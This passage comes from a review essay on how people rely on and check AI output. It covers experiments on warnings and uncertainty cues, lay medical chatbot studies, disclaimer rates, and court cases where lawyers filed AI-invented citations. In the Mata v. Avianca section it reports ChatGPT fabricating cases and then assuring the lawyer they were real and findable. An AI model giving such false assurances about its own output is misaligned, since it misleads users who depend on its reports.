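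People's initial trust in the system may matter more than any feature of the warning. The medical students followed ChatGPT's advice only about 15% of the time, while Bo and colleagues' control group followed even unhelpful advice 56% of the time. A warning could reduce reliance much more in the second group. No experiment varied initial trust to test this.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models as of October 2026. Their age matters less in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, because the researchers set how often the advice was wrong. But people who have since used better systems may trust AI more, and a warning may affect them differently.

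### Cues that mark particular answers

A cue that marks particular answers can help users find many more errors in the same checking time. Suppose a user has 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and has time to check 100. If she picks 100 at random, she will find five errors on average. If a cue marks 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and she checks those, she will find 40 errors. The other ten remain, and she may be less likely to look for them than she would be without the cue, because they are unmarked.

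A chatbot can provide such a cue by expressing doubt. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues used medical questions and a search tool built on a language model, and paired incorrect answers with statements of uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but ...") or in an impersonal form. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that expressions of uncertainty reduce overreliance on unreliable answers. The effect depends on the chatbot expressing doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong. If it wrote "I'm not sure" before every answer, the phrase would be no more informative than a general disclaimer.

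Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied whether users can tell how confident a model is in its answers. A language model may assign a probability of 95% to one answer and 55% to another but write both in the same assured tone, so the reader can't see that the second is much more likely to be wrong. According to Blanchard and colleagues, who review this research, Steyvers and colleagues found a systematic gap between models' knowledge and people's perception of it. When the model's explanations expressed its internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This approach can't expose errors that the model makes with high confidence.

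Bo and colleagues tested a cue that marks individual words alongside the general reminder. They highlighted words in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. On the logic questions, the highlighting reduced the share of unhelpful advice that people followed from 56% to 38%. The share of helpful advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 52%, but this change was not statistically significant. Appropriate reliance did not improve significantly, so in this experiment the more specific cue did no better than the general reminder.

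The highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about word choice rather than about the conclusion. A model can split its probability between "big" and "large" when the conclusion is the same either way, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. Participants knew what the colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice. Blanchard and colleagues list highlighting among the cues that have changed behaviour in some studies, so the result may depend on the task and on what is highlighted.

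Users can also benefit from knowing where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of such failures in three domains, and that people became better at finding errors and deciding when to rely on the system. Vicente and Matute's simulated system made all of its mistakes on one kind of sample, so a message naming that kind would have pointed users to every error, but they tested only a general warning and an overall error rate.

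But someone must know the pattern of failures before they can describe it. That pattern is much easier to identify in a system that sorts tissue samples than in a chatbot that answers questions about anything. Evidence from management consultants suggests that even experts in a field may struggle to identify which tasks AI does badly.

### Why sources help and explanations can mislead

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, divides ways of reducing overreliance into two broad groups. Some encourage users to consider the evidence themselves, and others help users understand the system and its reliability, for instance by explaining its output. The difference between evidence and explanation matters because a chatbot can offer both in one reply, and a user may take either as a reason to believe the answer.

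After a study in which participants thought aloud while using a chatbot, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They varied whether the model's answers came with explanations or sources, and whether the explanations contained inconsistencies, to separate their effects. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

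Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that the invented section of the housing act requires landlords to repair heating within 14 days because heating is an essential service. The explanation makes the claim sound more plausible, but it comes from the same model and gives her nothing new to check the claim against. To find the error, she would still have to locate the act and look for the section. A link to the act would save her most of that work, since she would only have to open it and look for the section.

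Explanations also led people to rate the answers as better and ask fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. If so, an answer with an explanation could do more harm than one without, because the explanation removes the sense that something is missing.

Some explanations do make an answer easier to verify. The path through a maze does this, and so does an inconsistent explanation. If a chatbot's answer puts a repair at £400 but lists parts for £150 and labour for £180, the reader can find the mistake by adding two numbers. An explanation seems to help when it contains something the user can check against the answer, and to mislead when it only supports the answer in more words.

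A source makes checking easier only for users who open it, and those who don't may take its presence as a sign of quality. The source may also be irrelevant, or the chatbot may have invented it. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources mainly make people more likely to attempt a check, while descriptions of where a system fails make the check more likely to succeed. They add that no study has tested this difference.

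### What studies have rarely or never measured

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they examined, although they are among the easiest for organisations to use. Cues about where a system tends to fail look more promising, but few studies have tested them. Blanchard and colleagues recommend making risky content visible and checking feasible rather than relying on a warning.

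They also cite the experiment by Bo and colleagues as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but this interpretation fits the results poorly. The reminder improved people's use of advice on the logic questions, while their ratings of the advice's accuracy did not fall. A study by Spearing and colleagues (2025) supports the point much better. They tried to discredit AI as a source of information before people read misinformation it had written. People came to trust AI less in general, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

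Most experiments can't show why a warning worked or failed, because they record only the outcome. According to the review's table, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. If a warning doesn't change people's final answers, it may have failed at any of these stages, and each failure calls for a different remedy. A more prominent notice could help someone who didn't see the first one, but not someone who searched for an error and missed it.

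Asking people how they felt about the system doesn't fill this gap. In one of the studies reviewed, people who chose between cars using a language model were more satisfied with the search than those using an ordinary search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate. Records of behaviour may be more revealing. Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot and logged what 77 people did while using it. Those who relied on the chatbot most tended to paste whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. Some hesitated over the false information and then accepted it, which their final answers alone would not show.

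There are few field studies of chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or employees, and little research on lasting differences between users. People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, so the people least able to spot errors may also be the least likely to look for them. Researchers have not yet studied this receptiveness together with reliance. It is also unknown whether users see a disclaimer as honest advice or as a company protecting itself, and whether this affects how much they check.

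The review found no study that compared how much people check different kinds of content. Users might check a legal citation or a medical dose more closely than a restaurant tip, but researchers have usually limited each experiment to one subject, such as medicine, so they can't tell whether the subject made people more careful. They could test this by giving the same people legal references and restaurant tips with equal error rates and recording which ones they look up.

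## Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots that advise patients, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Among people who used AI for this purpose, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Those who then decide not to see one are the last people who can catch an error in the chatbot's answer.

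Patients know their own situation better than they can judge a chatbot's answer. A large experiment in the United Kingdom tested how well participants could tell a chatbot what mattered and then decide which of its suggestions to accept.

### Ten scenarios and three models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults recruited through Prolific between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if they were happening to the reader. For each scenario, participants chose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing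 the intended answers, and naming at least one condition on that list counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

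Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the case.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
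| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all these answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

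On their own, the models almost always identified a relevant condition, so participants' poor results at identifying conditions must come largely from their conversations with the models. But the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average. Even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

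### Where information went missing

On average, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they worked alone. When participants consulted them, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but participants gave one in less than 34.5% of their answers. So in at least a third of cases, a relevant condition came up in the conversation and the participant didn't give it.

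To find out what happened before that point, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

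The participants left out details even though they had a written description in front of them, perhaps because they didn't know which ones mattered. A doctor would ask about the missing details. Knowing one's own symptoms is therefore less of an advantage than it seems, unless the person knows which ones to mention or the chatbot asks about them.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, the response focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the most serious example, two people sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to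 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only one reply, so neither could notice that the advice conflicted.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked at random from the models' suggestions would have done nearly as well. Two participants apparently judged the advice by how human the model seemed, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

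In some conversations, the participant did steer the model away from a mistake. One person seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and then used it to test the model's suggestions. This is a clever way to check an answer without medical training, because a condition becomes more plausible if it also explains the undisclosed symptom.

Testing the models on exam questions would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of participants succeeded with its help. Tests in which a language model played the patient would not have predicted the results either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

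The participants were not ill, and a real patient might try harder or be too frightened to think clearly. Someone had also already put the symptoms into words for the participants, an advantage that patients lack. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between ready-made cases like these and what patients first say. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones.

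### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old models. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether this will help real users. Much of the later research can't answer that question because it tests models without human participants.

One such test examined ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, and compared the system's advice with the level of care clinicians chose. According to *CARE-Bench*, the system recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases people could manage at home. A later preprint, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of this kind of failure to how researchers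 set up the test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes advised too little care.

A better model could prevent some of the failures in the British study by asking for the missing symptoms and suggesting fewer wrong conditions. But people could still overlook the right suggestion, and only an experiment with human participants can show how often they would.

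### Judging one answer at a time

People did better at rejecting bad advice when researchers asked them directly whether it was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. For the inaccurate answers, between 41.7% and 76.5% of participants disagreed that the answer was accurate, depending on the answer.

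| Inaccurate answer about | Tone | Disclaimer | Rejected it | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Tentative | No | 41.7% | 27.0% |
| Rash | Confident | No | 58.3% | 21.7% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | No | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Heartburn | Confident | Yes | 76.5% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | No | 71.3% | 17.4% |

Overall, participants rejected the inaccurate answers 58% of the time, accepted them 23% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. They also rejected 14% of the accurate answers. This is much better than picking at random, but the task was easier than using a chatbot at home because participants knew from the question that the answer might be wrong, and some of the errors were crude, such as the claim that heartburn "is never dangerous".

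Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily when they already know a symptom can be serious, as with chest pain or a child's fever. Their own figures fit this poorly, since people rejected the wrong answer about heartburn most often, and the one about chest pain was among the two they rejected least. Tone is another possible explanation, because people rejected both tentative answers less often than the three confident ones. "It's probably just eye strain" may be harder to call false than "never dangerous". Practice could also have helped, since the scenarios came in a fixed order. If their numbering reflects that order, the two wrong answers people rejected most were the last two they saw.

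The study can't separate these explanations because it did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. The researchers also judged which answers were accurate themselves, without having a clinician check. Participants only said what they would do, and they might act differently if they had real chest pain.

The results on disclaimers are even harder to interpret. Across the seven answers with a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. Across the eight without one, the paper reports a range of about 41% to 88%. The 41% is doubtful because the paper also reports that no more than 21% were neutral and no more than 16% disagreed for any of these answers. The disclaimers also varied in wording, and only one of the five inaccurate answers had one. The study therefore provides very little evidence on whether a disclaimer protects people from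 bad medical advice, although it gives no reason to rely on one.

### Whether training helps

Most patients know little about medicine or how chatbots fail. Doctors who have taken a course on AI know something about both, so how well they catch chatbot errors gives an idea of what training could achieve.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to a summary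 in NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

The preprint attributes this difference to automation bias, but part of it may be due to the correct advice that the comparison group received in the three altered cases, which probably raised its scores. A physician who noticed every error and ignored the advice would have lacked that help and might still have scored lower. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference was harm from bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a great deal without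 solving the problem.

Experience also seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers therefore gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

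Warnings about particular answers may help even people who have been trained to use AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

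This fits the earlier evidence that cues about particular answers can be more useful than general warnings, though the trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models had no particular tendency to repeat them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one, which would turn the light green.

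People may also know they should check a chatbot's answers and still not do it. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 177 American medical students, conducted between August and December 2024. Of the 157 who had used ChatGPT, 75 said they cross-checked its answers to medical-school questions half the time or less, and only 31 said they almost always did. By comparison, 66 said they almost always edited the output before using it. Editing is a poor substitute for checking, because a student can edit a text carefully and still leave a wrong dose in place.

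Students who rated their understanding of AI as moderate or advanced had 2.31 times the odds of checking more than half the time. Training might produce this habit, but students who are already careful may also be more likely to learn about AI. The response rate was only about 2.3%, so the respondents may not be typical, and the survey relied on self-reports.

### How often chatbots give medical disclaimers

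Most patients will never take a course on AI, so a disclaimer in the answer may be the only instruction they get on using it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

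The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, did so in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could be most dangerous.

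Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, which would bring the average for the four 2025 models to about 10%.

The study counted a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. The researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces, so the study doesn't cover standing notices on the chatbots' websites.

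A broader definition of a disclaimer gives a very different result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025 and counted advice to see a professional as well as statements about the model's limits. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. The models also recommended urgent care more often when the case was more urgent. This advice is probably more useful to a patient than "I am not a doctor", because it tells them what to do next. However, Reis and colleagues had rated a third of the questions as suitable for self-care or a delayed appointment, so referring nearly everyone to a professional could lead to alarm fatigue.

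Other counts suggest that disclaimers are still common in some settings. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten chatbots on low back pain and found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to written questions, but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in none of their answers about images. Yet in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, the older GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found rates as low as 1% to 2% for OpenAI's models on chest X-rays by late 2024. Both studies looked for explicit statements about the model's limits, so the difference may come from the questions or the versions of the model.

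A disclaimer may also be a poor sign of whether a particular answer is risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no linear correlation, for DeepSeek R1, between how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. A patient who double-checked only the answers with a disclaimer would have gained little from the distinction.

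## Lawyers who filed court cases invented by AI

Lawyers in the United States have filed AI-invented material in hundreds of known cases, even though they should be among the people best able to catch an AI error. They are trained to read court decisions, they can usually find out within minutes whether a cited case exists, and they can stop a mistake by not filing the document. They also have a duty to check, whether or not they suspect a particular citation. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Judges can fine those who break the rule.

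### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The judge's opinion, *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), reconstructs what Schwartz did.

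Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and thought was a kind of "super search engine". When he asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and it produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

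Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca checked the style but did not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. The judge could not find them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz compiled what ChatGPT had given him, and LoDuca signed that submission too.

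The excerpts didn't read like real decisions. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man whom the airline had denied boarding. Its citation leads to an unrelated case. Schwartz had looked for the full text and failed to find it, which was a sign that the case might be fake. But he testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up".

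Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. In May, he told the court that this assurance had misled him. In June, he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Regardless of when Schwartz asked, the reply was a weak check because it came from the same system as the cases.

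Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from around the world on such filings. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes a decision if the court found or implied, in more than a passing reference, that someone relied on content hallucinated by AI. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

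On 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries (59%) involve people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involve lawyers. Of the entries for lawyers, 18 date from 2023 and 2024 combined, 207 from 2025 and 361 from about the first nine months of 2026. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of these entries, with a median of $3,000. Some of the others record only a warning.

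These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Let *N* be that number, *e* the share of drafts with invented material, *d* the share of those that lawyers catch, and *c* the share of the rest that someone else catches and a court discusses in a decision that reaches Charlotin. The count is then

*N* × *e*(1 − *d*) × *c*.

The database's 587 entries are consistent with both careful and careless checking by lawyers, because a fake case that a lawyer deletes before filing leaves no trace. Suppose lawyers prepared a million filings with AI and 2% of the drafts, or 20,000, contained invented material. If lawyers caught 95% of these, 1,000 would reach the courts, and the database would hold more than half of them. If lawyers caught only 50%, 10,000 would reach the courts, and the database would hold about 6%.

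For the same reason, the larger number of self-represented people doesn't show that lawyers check more carefully. The growth since 2023 is also hard to interpret, because lawyers may be using AI more, and judges and opponents may have become better at spotting its mistakes.

In the listed cases, someone other than the person who filed the document usually caught the errors. Avianca's lawyers did so in *Mata*. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out invented quotations in a government lawyer's brief, and the court confirmed that they were invented. Courts have also criticised lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

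### A brief drafted with a tool sold to lawyers

*United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerns invented quotations attributed to real cases. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career, represented John Farris in his appeal of a sentencing increase for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, and he prepared the reply brief the same way.

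The brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the judges suspicious. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Howe admitted that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft. Six hours was more than enough time to look up three quotations. Like the medical students who edited ChatGPT's answers more consistently than they checked them, he seems to have worked on the text without checking it.

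The court wrote that lawyers have "an ethical obligation to verify the citations and propositions they submit to courts", whatever tools they use. It warned that AI can introduce inaccuracies "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and it faulted Howe for relying on staff to supervise the AI's work. The opinion doesn't mention any warning from CoCounsel, and the court's reasoning didn't require one, because the duty to verify comes from the lawyer's role.

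The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who had not written the briefs, had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) object in *When the Tool Breaks* that Thomson Reuters had marketed CoCounsel as reliable but was not a party to any proceeding. Whether an AI company should pay for such errors is a separate legal question.

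### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

A lawyer can discover that a draft is unreliable by looking up only some of its citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. Anyone who looked up ten of the 60 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. By his own account, the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

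Lawyers' explanations may be unreliable, because someone who faces a penalty has a reason to appear unlucky or overworked. One New York lawyer told a court that she checks citations by hand against legal databases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge said this was obviously false in that case, since a manual check would have exposed the fakes at once. An admission that makes the lawyer look worse, such as the three rounds of AI review, is more credible.

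Delegation is the best-documented cause, because it appears in testimony and in the courts' findings. When several people handle a document, each can assume that someone else has checked it. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and Howe relied on his staff. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon winery dispute, one of the clients may have helped generate the 15 fake citations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

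Some lawyers also delegated the check to a chatbot. A lawyer in Louisiana learned from a law clerk that his first draft contained invented quotations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he asked Claude, which had written the brief, to correct them, and then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

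Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that half of the firms were solo practices and 90% had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small firms often have heavy caseloads and little support. But small firms dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for many of the cases even if they were no more careless than large ones.

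Trust in tools sold for legal work probably explains some cases. Pfefferkorn cites a study that found high levels of hallucination in legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, despite industry claims that such tools avoid it. She argues that companies' marketing "shouldn't outgun their disclaimers". But Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries for lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These figures can't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each.

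### Reminders and penalties

The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, proposed a rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text. Many commenters thought the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

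Two years after proposing the rule, the same court received a brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, writes that the problem is "getting worse—not better" despite news stories, training courses and appeals from judges. She adds that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, if it ever was. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. They fined her $2,500 and, according to Vaquill, wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

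Courts have also penalised people who did not write the faulty text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) describes a judge in Alabama criticising a law firm for apparently lacking controls on AI that it paid for and encouraged its lawyers to use. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that a judge fined one lawyer $5,000 and three others $1,000 to $3,000 each over the same filing, although the lawyer fined $5,000 had taken responsibility for the errors. Such penalties give colleagues a reason to check each other's work.

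It is unknown whether penalties reduce errors. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* kept citing false cases after warnings much stronger than any chatbot's notice. After his first brief, the judge ordered him to explain why she should not penalise him, and his response contained another false citation. She reminded him that using AI did not excuse him from verifying his cases, and he then filed a proposed reply that cited yet another nonexistent case. She entered judgment against his client without a trial and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's costs. His client lost the case because he did not make checks that only he could have made, though one stubborn lawyer can't show that warnings fail in general.

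Publicity hasn't ended the problem either. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the *Mata* story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. The database can't show how many lawyers learned from the story, because it lists only cases with such mistakes.

### Automatic citation checks

Citations are unusually well suited to automatic checking because a program can compare them with a record that the AI did not write. The program will catch some kinds of error better than others.

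| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese* in *Mata* | Looking up the citation |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Three quotations in *Farris* | Searching the source for the words |
| Real case, wrong description | *Washington* in *Farris* | Reading the decision |

A program can do the first two checks easily and reliably if it has access to the full text of the sources. It has to match the name and the citation together. *Varghese* cites a case called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, and the Supreme Court decided a case with that name, but at a different citation and on a different question. The third check requires judgement. Elrod observes that AI now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real cases, so a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss more errors.

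Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, PelAIkan, and offers sample reports and demonstrations. No published study appears to have tested whether such programs reduce errors in filings more than reminders do. The closest evidence comes from other settings. Blanchard and colleagues found that cues that make checking easier, such as links to sources, had more reliable effects than general warnings.

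Automated checks also don't help if lawyers can skip them. The court in *Couvrette* found that the lawyers had not run their citations through a citator, a service that lawyers used long before chatbots to trace how later courts have treated a case. A court could avoid this problem by automatically checking every document at filing and returning any citation it could not match. The lawyer would then learn about the fake case before the opponent or the judge spent time looking for it.

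## Developers reviewing AI code and approving agents' actions

Many software teams already check code changes before they take effect. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the shared code. A colleague reviews it, automated tests may run on it, and someone then merges it. If the change causes problems later, a developer can often revert it to restore the earlier code. AI tools make this process harder to sustain because they write code much faster than people can read it.

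### A company that doubled its output

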